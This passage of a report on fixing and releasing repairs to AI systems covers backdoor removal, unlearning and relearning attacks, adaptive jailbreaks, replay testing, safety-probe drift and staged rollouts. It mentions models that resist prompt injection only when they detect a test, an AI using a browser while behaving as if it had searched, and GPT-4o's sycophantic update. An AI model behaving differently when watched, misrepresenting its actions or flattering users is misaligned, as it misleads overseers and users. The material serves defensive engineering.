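Later tests were much less favourable. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on four datasets. In one example, they changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models answered "English" both to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and to the same sentence ending in "is not". Models edited with the statement that her language is *not* English also tended to produce "English". All nine methods failed on such negations, and their scores dropped sharply when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits probably link a name to a word without changing what the model can do with the fact.

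Some of the earlier success came from lenient tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) describes a common test that gives the model the correct beginning of the answer at each step, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest. Every method did worse when the models had to write the whole answer themselves.

Editing may still be useful for correcting a few isolated facts, but it is a poor fix for the email assistant. If the assistant gives out an old support number, its provider can put the right one in the system prompt and remove it just as easily. ROME edits facts about a subject, so it has no obvious entry to change when the assistant obeys a stranger's email.

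### Removing hidden triggers

Kim and colleagues' own method for removing backdoors, NEEDLE, also makes rank-one changes to weight matrices. It averages the difference between the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger to find a direction *b* associated with the backdoor. This direction overlaps with directions the model uses when it refuses harmful requests, and in one test on the Gemma model, removing *b* from the weights raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

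NEEDLE therefore finds four directions associated with refusal and subtracts their part from *b*, leaving a remainder *u*. It then changes each affected matrix to

*W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²*

The term *bᵀW* measures how much the matrix writes in the backdoor direction, and dividing by the squared length of *u* makes the subtraction cancel that amount exactly. Because *u* is at right angles to the refusal directions, the matrix's contribution to refusal stays the same. NEEDLE repeats this layer by layer and corrects small errors that build up. With these additions, harmful answers in the same test rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

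| Repair | Backdoor success, Gemma | Backdoor success, Qwen | Average loss of ability, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | None |
| CROW, an earlier method | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

A repair should be judged on more than how often the backdoor still works. On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors but raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for NEEDLE. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests. One of these still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen, probably because NEEDLE is designed to protect the model's ability to refuse.

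The main limitation is that an engineer must already know the trigger. An engineer may know it after someone has caught an attack, but a provider that only suspects a supplier of tampering with an update won't know what to look for. Some researchers try to remove unknown triggers by planting a known one and then removing it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor can also remove others. A related method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) left attacks with average success rates between 2.9% and 5.9% in three models, with accuracy on clean inputs of around 95%. These are good results, but the researchers could measure them only because they knew which triggers to test. A provider with a suspect model doesn't know this, so it can't tell whether an attacker's trigger still works.

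### Unlearning

Sometimes a model has learned dangerous information, such as how to write malicious code. Unlearning trains the model to do badly on questions about the dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Researchers test whether the knowledge is gone with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model briefly to see if the knowledge comes back.

Unlearned knowledge usually comes back quickly with further training. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested several unlearning methods, most of which pushed accuracy on the forgotten material below 40%, where guessing would score about 35%. After one pass of training on similar but different examples, accuracy rose above 45%, and after five passes it was about 50%. The paper's own method stayed below 40%. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey,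 reports that Lucki and colleagues restored most of a model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning mainly hides knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

This is a serious weakness for an open model, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune it. A hosted model is safer as long as its provider doesn't let customers fine-tune it. But if ten unrelated examples can undo the repair, the provider's own next update might undo it by accident. Engineers would have to test for the forgotten knowledge again after every later change to the weights, even unrelated ones.

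Newer methods hold up better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that its method allowed less recovery of forgotten material than an existing one, even when both started from the same accuracy on that material and had damaged the prediction of ordinary text by similar amounts. The improvement therefore didn't come from damaging the model more. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, in a model that handles images and text, accuracy on forgotten visual knowledge rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after relearning on a fifth of the forgotten data. That is encouraging, although visual knowledge may be easier to forget than a skill that draws on many parts of programming.

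Unlearning can also weaken knowledge that it is supposed to keep. In the 2025 comparison, relearning also improved the models' performance on the retained material. The researchers suggest that the relearning examples taught something useful for both the unlearned and the retained material, but unlearning could also have suppressed some of the retained knowledge, which relearning then restored.

### Safety patches that leave the weights alone

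A developer can also change a model's behaviour by attaching a small patch. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put 50 learned "virtual tokens" in front of every input. These work like a system prompt, but are lists of numbers with no equivalent in words. For a model with seven billion weights, the patch adds roughly 200,000 numbers (about 0.003%), few enough to send to customers as a separate file.

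The developer needs a safer model to copy. They first train the patch to make the old model reproduce the safer model's answers, then train it to make the old model prefer those answers to its own unsafe ones. Arif and colleagues found that both stages were necessary, because the first alone improved safety only slightly and the second alone made the writing worse.

Researchers tested patches for toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests on several small open models. The patch against toxic language reduced it substantially, both on prompts kept out of training and on a different dataset. The patch against gender bias came close to matching the results of a safer model. In both cases, fluency stayed similar to the safer model's. A short written instruction to be safe or unbiased achieved much less than the patches. However, toxic completions and gendered language appear in normal use,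 so good results on them are weak evidence that a patch would stop someone who keeps rewriting an attack until it works.

A practical advantage of the patch file is that removing it restores the old model exactly. After further fine-tuning, this can be guaranteed only if someone has kept the old weights. But when customers run the model themselves, anyone who wants the unsafe behaviour can leave the patch out. For a hosted assistant, where the provider controls every input, a patch could work as a stopgap while the developer retrains the model.

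### Answers that get worse

Any of these repairs can break something that used to work, and average scores can hide it. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips.

Suppose engineers retrain the email assistant to resist injections and test both versions on 1,000 harmless requests. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the retrained version gets 30 requests wrong that the original got right.

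| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 1,000 tasks from 90% to 92%, but the new version fails 30 tasks that the old one got right. It must then have corrected 50 old mistakes, and 30 of its 80 remaining mistakes are new. The average shows only a gain of two percentage points, but users who relied on one of those 30 tasks will find that a feature that worked yesterday fails today. At a million similar requests a day, there would be 30,000 such failures. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that users found worse in ways the company's tests had not prevented.

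Published rates aren't always comparable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by only the cases that the old version got right, so the same 30 flips give a rate of 30/900, or 3.3%. They compared successive versions of small open models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In the comparisons studied on one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of those, so the rate was at least 8% (10/125). These were general upgrades with many changes at once, so a narrow security repair may cause fewer flips. Each model also answered each problem only once, and another attempt might have succeeded.

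Developers can try to limit flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach by Xie and colleagues that constrains the negative flip rate to be zero or below a chosen limit. In practice, they train the new model on its new task while rewarding it for imitating the old model's output. For a security repair, engineers would have to exclude the attacks from the imitation training, or the new model would learn to repeat the old model's failures on them.

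Another remedy, from Sheng and Lu, is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. They found no single sign that predicted these errors for every task and every update. A further problem for security repairs is that the old model still has the weakness. An attacker who learned which requests go to the old model could write an injection that would be sent there, which would reopen the exposure window for everyone whose mail that model handles.

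## Testing a fix, and how long to test

How long engineers should test a retrained model or an updated filter depends on what problems their tests can find and how quickly, and on how much harm each hour of delay causes.

### What a fix has to pass

Suppose the email assistant's engineers have a candidate fix for a malicious message that steals mail. They need evidence on four points:

- The known attack fails. Engineers should send the original message many times, because a language model's answer can change from one run to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that a prompt the model usually refuses can still get a harmful answer if someone repeats it often enough. If a fix has only cut an attack's success rate to 2%, ten runs will all look clean 82% of the time.
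- Variants of the attack fail. Engineers reword the message, translate it or move it into an attachment. They should keep some variants away from whoever builds the fix, so that nobody can train on them. Anthropic did this with an early version of its filters. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the test set included entirely new jailbreaks and others written specifically to get past a classifier.
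- Harmless use still works. In the same tests, the filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real users, which is about 19 conversations. For a retrained model, engineers also have to look for negative flips.
- The other safeguards still work. A change to the model can upset a filter that nobody touched, and a stricter filter can hide attacks from a monitor that sees only what gets through.

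Software can do most of the first and third checks within hours. The second takes longer because somebody has to think of the variants. Engineers easily forget the fourth because the fix wasn't supposed to affect the other safeguards.

### Replaying recorded traffic

To check how a fix affects harmless use, engineers can compare the old and new versions on stored requests, as Cisco does with its text rules. Suppose they replay a million emails, and the old filter blocks 1,000 while the new one blocks 1,200. The net increase of 200 could come from 350 emails that only the new filter blocks and 150 that only the old one blocks. The engineers then have 500 emails to read instead of a million. Some of the 350 may be harmless, and some of the 150 may be attacks. The comparison won't reveal attacks that both versions miss.

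A model is harder to replay than a filter, because a conversation depends on what the model said earlier. OpenAI's solution is to keep a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and let the new model write only the next answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those seen after release.

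For misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. On the subset where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. Replay was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was on what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

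Williams and colleagues blame most of the large errors on differences between their test environment and the live service, not on changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is a good reason to replay both versions in the same test environment instead of comparing the new version's replay with the old version's live record. Many of the distortions should then affect both versions equally.

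Replay has another advantage over tests that engineers write themselves, because models are less likely to recognise it as a test. A model that resists injections only when it detects signs of a test would pass the engineers' tests but remain vulnerable in real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every traditional test as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

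OpenAI's sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which was reasonable for measuring ordinary chat. A provider checking a fix for prompt injection would need to include both, because hidden instructions often arrive in files and company email.

If an agent uses tools, replaying its work could send real emails. One solution is to give the new model the recorded results of the old model's tool calls. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this mock replay and compares the two versions' observations, inferences and final verdicts without contacting any live system. Mock replay suits the email assistant well when the recorded results include the malicious message, because engineers can see whether the new model obeys it. But if the new model runs a search that the old one didn't, there is no recorded result to give it.

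Williams and colleagues filled such gaps with a second language model that imitates the tools. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code the agent had been working on, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared a real record with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. When the simulator had all these aids, the third model chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the simulator had none of them, the figure was 11.6%. The test covered programming tasks by OpenAI's staff, and a mailbox may be harder or easier to imitate.

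Testing against live services gives more realistic results but can damage the services. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests changes to its recommendation software by replaying the same sample of recorded requests to the old and new versions. In one case, a proposed change sent badly formed data to a shared service, and the affected machines couldn't serve anyone until engineers restarted them. Meta now sends much of this traffic to separate copies of its services, which use less than 1% as much capacity as the live ones. Over 90 days, programs on these copies crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the machines that serve users. Keeping full copies of everything would cost too much, so some test traffic still reaches live services, where monitors cancel an experiment if errors persist. Cancelling an experiment can't undo an email that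 has already been sent, so the assistant's engineers should disconnect its sending tool before they replay anything.

### What a clean result is worth

If a fix survives *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, that limit is about 0.1%. The rule follows from the chance of *n* clean trials in a row, which is (1 − *q*)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability *q*. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

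Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. For a provider that handles a million emails a day, a limit of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. To show that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless emails, engineers would need to test about 300,000 harmless emails without a single block. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

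The rule also assumes that any failure would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is harmless, and advises checking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If the program that grades the assistant's answers detects only half of the failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate.

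Trials are often less independent than they look. Engineers might have a language model write 100 versions of each of 30 malicious emails. If the versions of one email nearly always succeed or fail together, the engineers have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the limit is about 10%.

Even 3,000 independent trials are a poor guide to an attacker's success rate, because an attacker can choose what to send next. Suppose 1 wording in 10,000 gets past the fix. A test of 3,000 random wordings will miss it 74% of the time. An attacker who automates random attempts will need about 10,000 on average to find a wording that works, and can then send it to every user. The engineers' estimate for a random wording may be correct, but the success rate after the attacker's search could be close to 100%. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a similar pattern across 12 defences. Most had attack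 success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate each test prompt's probability *P* of success, even if it is tiny, rather than recording only whether the prompt succeeded. They then track how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They found that −ln(−ln *P*) for the most dangerous prompt rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts works once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000. An engineer who counted only successes would probably have seen none so far, but continuing the line gives about 1 in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000.

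In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts based on a sample of 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true risk for 90,000 prompts 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a weakness deserves more work. But the tested models are from 2024, and the method assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones. It can help a provider predict what will happen when many people try similar things, but it is much less useful for predicting what will happen when one person studies the fix.

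For that person, effort is a better measure than a failure rate. The provider can explain the fix to skilled testers, pay them to try to break it, and record how long they take. A result such as "four people who knew how the fix worked failed to break it in two days" is harder to express as a percentage, but the provider learns more from it about what an attacker would have to do.

### Filters that drift when the model changes

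Some filters use a model's internal states instead of its text. The usual kind is a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score from the numbers the model produces while processing a prompt. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already produced those numbers. Anthropic uses one as the first stage of a newer filter system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of requests to a more thorough classifier, and the whole system would have refused only 0.05%.

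A probe depends on the exact model it was built for, and a security repair may change that model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory rarely hurt the probes' performance much. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the comparisons, depending on the method.

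AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, though. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a provider updates the model but keeps both the probe and its threshold. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and made 18 comparisons over 16 public updates to open models with up to nine billion weights.

| Updates | Comparisons | False positives at least doubled | False positives at least halved |
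| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly from a raw model to one trained to follow instructions | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| New releases and later training steps, mostly of instruction-following models | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from its raw version to its instruction-following one, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At a million harmless requests a day, the number wrongly flagged would rise from about 10,000 to more than 150,000. An engineer who checked only AUROC would have approved the update. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70, and by those criteria none of the 18 had gone stale.

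For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold cuts off the top 1%. If an update raises every score, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will reach the threshold. The order of the prompts hasn't changed, so AUROC stays the same. In the real updates, both the average and the spread of the scores changed. Together these two changes explained the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons whose results Shire and Kim had predicted in advance.

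An update can also push scores down. On version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-following model, the old threshold caught 36.5% of harmful prompts, down from 73.8% before the update, and false positives fell to about a twentieth of their former rate. This failure is the more dangerous one because users don't complain when a filter wrongly flags fewer of their prompts. It happened in only one comparison, which isn't enough to say how common it is.

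The repair is easy if the provider has kept some harmless prompts. Engineers run 1,000 of them through the updated model and move the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target, so a target of 1% became at most 1.02%. Nobody has to label new examples or retrain the probe. Counting how many stored prompts reached the old threshold also worked well as a warning. Across many layers of the models in that group, the count caught 94% of the cases where false positives had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC. It gave a false alarm in about 11% of the other cases.

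Resetting the threshold may not restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral case with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset, so engineers also need labelled attacks to test with. The stored prompts must resemble what users currently write, and attackers must not be able to add to them. If the ten highest-scoring prompts in the set of 1,000 are really attacks, the new threshold ends up above every harmless prompt, and the filter catches less than 2% of harmful ones.

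Nobody has shown that any particular company's filters fail this way. The table also can't show which kind of update is riskier, because turning a raw model into an assistant is a much larger change than most security fixes, and the researchers fed prompts to the two groups of models differently. In a smaller experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned versions of one Mistral model on different data and found that safety training moved the false-positive rate much further from its target than general training did, though they ran each version only once. Still, a fix that makes a model safer may be especially likely to disrupt its filters, and checking 1,000 stored prompts takes so little time that I see no good reason to skip it.

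### When to stop testing

For decades, system administrators have had to decide when to install ordinary patches. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) weigh the risk of bugs in a new patch against the risk of being hacked before installing it. A summary of their work, *When should one apply security patches?*, places the best time to patch where the curve for the expected loss from a bad patch crosses the curve for the expected loss from an attack. A provider deciding how long to test its own fix faces a similar choice.

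A simple model with invented numbers shows what matters. Suppose each hour of waiting costs *L* in harm from the attack, and releasing a bad fix costs *C*. Before testing, the chance that the fix is bad is *p*. Testing finds faults quickly at first and then more slowly, and engineers correct what they find, so after *t* hours the chance has fallen to *p*·exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how fast they learn. The expected total cost is

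*Lt + Cp·exp(−kt)*

Another hour of testing is worthwhile as long as it saves more than it costs. The saving per hour is *kCp*·exp(−*kt*) and the cost is *L*. Setting them equal and solving for *t* gives the best testing time:

*t = (1/k)·ln(kCp/L)*

If *kCp* is no greater than *L*, even the first hour of testing costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

Suppose a bad fix would cost $5 million, the chance that the fix is bad is 10% (*p* = 0.1), and *k* = 0.1 per hour, so the remaining chance halves about every seven hours of testing. If waiting costs $2,000 an hour, the provider should test for about 32 hours, which lowers the chance of a bad fix to 0.4% and gives an expected total cost of about $84,000. The cost of waiting equals the expected cost of a bad fix after about 24 hours, but stopping then would raise the expected total to about $94,000.

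| Situation | Cost of waiting per hour | Best testing time | Expected total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stopgap | $2,000 | 32 hours | $84,000 |
| A stopgap that cuts the harm to $200 | $200 | 55 hours | $13,000 |
| The same stopgap, if it also costs users $1,000 an hour | $1,200 | 37 hours | $57,000 |
| Ten thefts an hour at $2,000 each | $20,000 | 9 hours | $383,000 |
| The same thefts with the exits closed | $5,000 | 23 hours | $165,000 |

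A stopgap reduces the harm during testing and gives engineers time to test more thoroughly. With the $200 stopgap, still releasing after 32 hours would cost about $26,000, twice as much as waiting for 55. *L* should also include the inconvenience to users. The last row includes it, using the earlier figures for closing the exits, and the stopgap still saves the provider a lot of money. If there is no stopgap and the harm is $50,000 an hour or more, the provider should release the fix at once.

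The best testing time depends only weakly on *C* and *p*, neither of which is known well. Doubling *C*, the cost of a bad fix, adds seven hours. We have some old evidence about *p* from ordinary software. *Talos* (2017) found nine vulnerabilities that took two to six attempts to patch correctly. Adam Shostack, who worked on the 2002 study, later wrote that vendors had replaced about 1 patch in 6, mostly within 30 days. Using that rate instead of 1 in 10 would add about five hours. The speed of learning, *k*, matters more. If *k* doubles to 0.2 because engineers run more tests in parallel or choose better ones, the best time drops from 32 hours to 20.

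Several of the model's assumptions can be badly wrong. One is that *L* is constant, but an attack usually spreads. If the harm starts at $2,000 an hour and grows by 5% an hour, the best testing time falls to about 21 hours. *L* can also be unknown, as when a researcher reports a flaw privately. Finally, the provider may consider only its own losses. It will then test for too long, because thefts hurt users, while complaints about a broken update go to the provider.

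The model leaves out the risk that publishing a fix alerts attackers. This matters little when a provider quietly updates its own servers, but a patch that customers install themselves shows attackers where the flaw was. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) reports that few attacks usually exist when a patch first comes out, so administrators could wait a little at low risk. That assumption is less safe now. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will let attackers develop exploits very quickly once a flaw and its patch are public, and attackers were using the LMDeploy flaw within 13 hours. Publication therefore makes an incomplete fix more dangerous, because it points attackers to a weakness that is still partly open. This is a reason to test longer before publishing, if the flaw is still secret, and to install faster afterwards.

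Delays in installing a patch may be longer than the time spent testing it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which the main delay is in installing patches, not writing them, and 8.5% of systems are still open to attack a year later. Where customers update their own machines, testing a patch for ten fewer hours would make little difference to those who install it months late.

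The most doubtful assumption is that enough testing can push the chance of a bad fix almost to zero. Some faults appear only in live use, so replay can't find them. Suppose they account for half of the original 10%. The best testing time then falls from 32 hours to 25, because there is less for the tests to find. However long the provider tests, it still has a 5% chance of losing $5 million, or $250,000 on average. It can reduce that expected loss only by limiting how many users a bad fix reaches and ensuring that engineers can quickly undo it.

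## Releasing a fix in stages and reversing it

Cisco designed the release system for its AI filters so that it can release a fix in stages and reverse it. Swanda and colleagues explain that the main danger in updating a filter is an unexpected change in what it blocks, which can disrupt customers who relied on the old behaviour.

### Running old and new versions side by side

Cisco doesn't change a version of its filters after deploying it. It deploys each update as a separate version that runs alongside the earlier ones, and a central program decides which version handles each customer's requests. Engineers release the update by directing customers' requests to the new version, and undo it by directing them back. Because the old version is still running, nobody has to rebuild it in an emergency. This also lets software engineers patch other parts of the system without waiting for the long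 checks on a new classifier.

Cisco usually keeps one version in production and another in shadow deployment. The shadow version processes real traffic, but its decisions have no effect. If only the shadow version would block an email, the email still arrives, and engineers can study the disagreement later. This lets them test against current customer traffic, which stored prompts may not resemble. But customers can't report a mistaken block if the email was delivered, so a reviewer has to judge whether blocking it would have been a mistake. The shadow version also doesn't block any attacks, so the exposure window stays open while it runs.

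Shadow deployment of a model has the same limits as replay. Engineers can't see how a whole conversation with the new version would have gone, and they have to disconnect the new version's tools.

A text-matching rule takes the shorter of Cisco's two paths. After comparing the new rules with the old ones on stored prompts, engineers test the complete filter system in a staging environment and then release the rules gradually to customers. Shadow deployment is optional because the effects of a rule are fairly predictable. A new classifier, or a change to the logic that combines the filters' results, goes through eight steps over several days to weeks:

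1. Engineers add the change to the main code, which creates a new version of the filters.
2. They install it in a test environment beside the current version.
3. They run it on a selected set of prompts.
4. The threat-intelligence team and the classifier's owners review the differences between the two versions.
5. Engineers adjust the text rules to correct systematic mistakes.
6. When the remaining problems are small enough, they start a shadow deployment.
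7. They analyse what the new version flags, and look for any increase.
8. They move customers over gradually, and can move them back.

The decision to proceed depends on changes in the false-positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of all requests flagged. Swanda and colleagues write that production use has validated the platform, but they report no measured release times or failure rates. Without these figures, it is unclear how often the eight steps have stopped a bad classifier or how many attacks succeeded while customers waited for a fix.

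### What the first stage can detect

A staged release limits the damage from a bad fix, but it leaves users in the later stages unprotected for longer. Suppose the email assistant's provider gives a fix to 1% of users for 6 hours, to 10% for the next 12 and to half for 12 more, before releasing it to everyone. The delay does as much harm as leaving all users unprotected for about 23 hours, which costs about $455,000 if thefts cost $20,000 an hour. In the earlier example, faults that appear only in live use cost $250,000 on average, so this schedule would lose money even if it caught every such fault in the first stage. If the provider has closed the exits, waiting costs only $5,000 an hour. The staged release then costs about $114,000 and is worthwhile if it prevents at least half of the expected loss from those faults.

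The provider could shorten the stages, but its engineers would then see fewer failures in each one. If all users together receive a million emails a day, 1% of users receive about 417 an hour. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 of those emails has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in six hours but only a 34% chance in one hour, and engineers may not notice it when it appears.

The first stage shows even less about whether the fix stops the attack. If attackers send 200 malicious messages an hour, about 12 will reach the first group in six hours. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 54% chance that all 12 fail even if the fix does nothing. Small stages are mainly useful for finding side effects, and the fix's protection has to be tested by people who try to break it. An attacker with an account in the first group can also begin studying the fix before most users have it.

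*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their Australian counterpart, recommends considering a different pace for urgent security fixes than for routine updates. It sets no speeds, because companies and their customers accept different amounts of risk. It also recommends written limits on error rates and an emergency stop for the rollout. These are especially useful in an urgent release, because staff don't have to agree on what counts as a failure while one is happening.

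### The CrowdStrike failure

CISA issued this advice three months after the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers. The company's Falcon software puts a program called a sensor on each machine to watch for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. New versions of the sensor, including its AI models, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, which tells the sensor what patterns of behaviour to look for, went out without these stages.

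At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a content update to gather data on possible attack techniques. Windows machines that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, after it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. Customers who kept their sensor software a version or two behind were still vulnerable if their version dated from February or later.

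CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to patterns defined with 21 fields, when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the two new patterns required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20 and reached invalid memory. Because this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine.

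Several checks had failed to find the mismatch:

- During development, all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the last field.
- A stress test in March used a pattern that matched any possible value.
- The program that checked new content assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- Four earlier patterns had worked on customers' machines, but none of them used the last field.

CrowdStrike cited those four earlier successes as one reason it trusted the July update. They were weak evidence because all four avoided the same field, so none tested what happens when a pattern uses it.

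A staged release would probably have revealed the fault quickly. The sensor failed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity, so half an hour on a few thousand machines should have been enough. The update was meant to gather data, not to block a known attack, so a half-hour delay would have done little harm.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content little over an hour after releasing it, but that didn't repair machines that had already received it. The faulty file was still on their disks, and because Falcon's driver loads early when Windows starts, many machines crashed again before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to try restarting, preferably on a wired network because it connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in safe mode and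 delete the file by hand, and an encrypted disk might also require a recovery key. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 25 July. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests that use every field. It also began releasing content in stages, starting with a small group of machines and pausing to collect data before each expansion. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can also set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or pin a machine to one version of the content, and that a sensor now puts itself into a safe mode when it detects repeated crashes. Safe mode addresses the failed rollback most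 directly, because a machine can recover without first contacting CrowdStrike. The company doesn't report how many bad updates these controls have caught.

Engineers can also cause an outage by letting one change bypass an otherwise careful release process. In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was updating its filters to protect customers against a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It released the first change gradually. Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare’s own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter of its web* (2025) reports that engineers then disabled an internal testing tool, and this change spread worldwide without stages and triggered an outage. The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes, according to TechInformed.

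A similar failure the previous month involved Cloudflare's machine-learning filter, which scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The filter's model gets its list of input features from a file. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of this file. The file then went to every machine on the network, where it exceeded the software's size limit and made the software fail. This happened without any change to the model's weights or the filter's rules, so a provider should also stage changes to the data files and settings that its filters depend on.

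### The GPT-4o rollback

A change in a model's manner may be harder to recognise than a crash. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, reinforce their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

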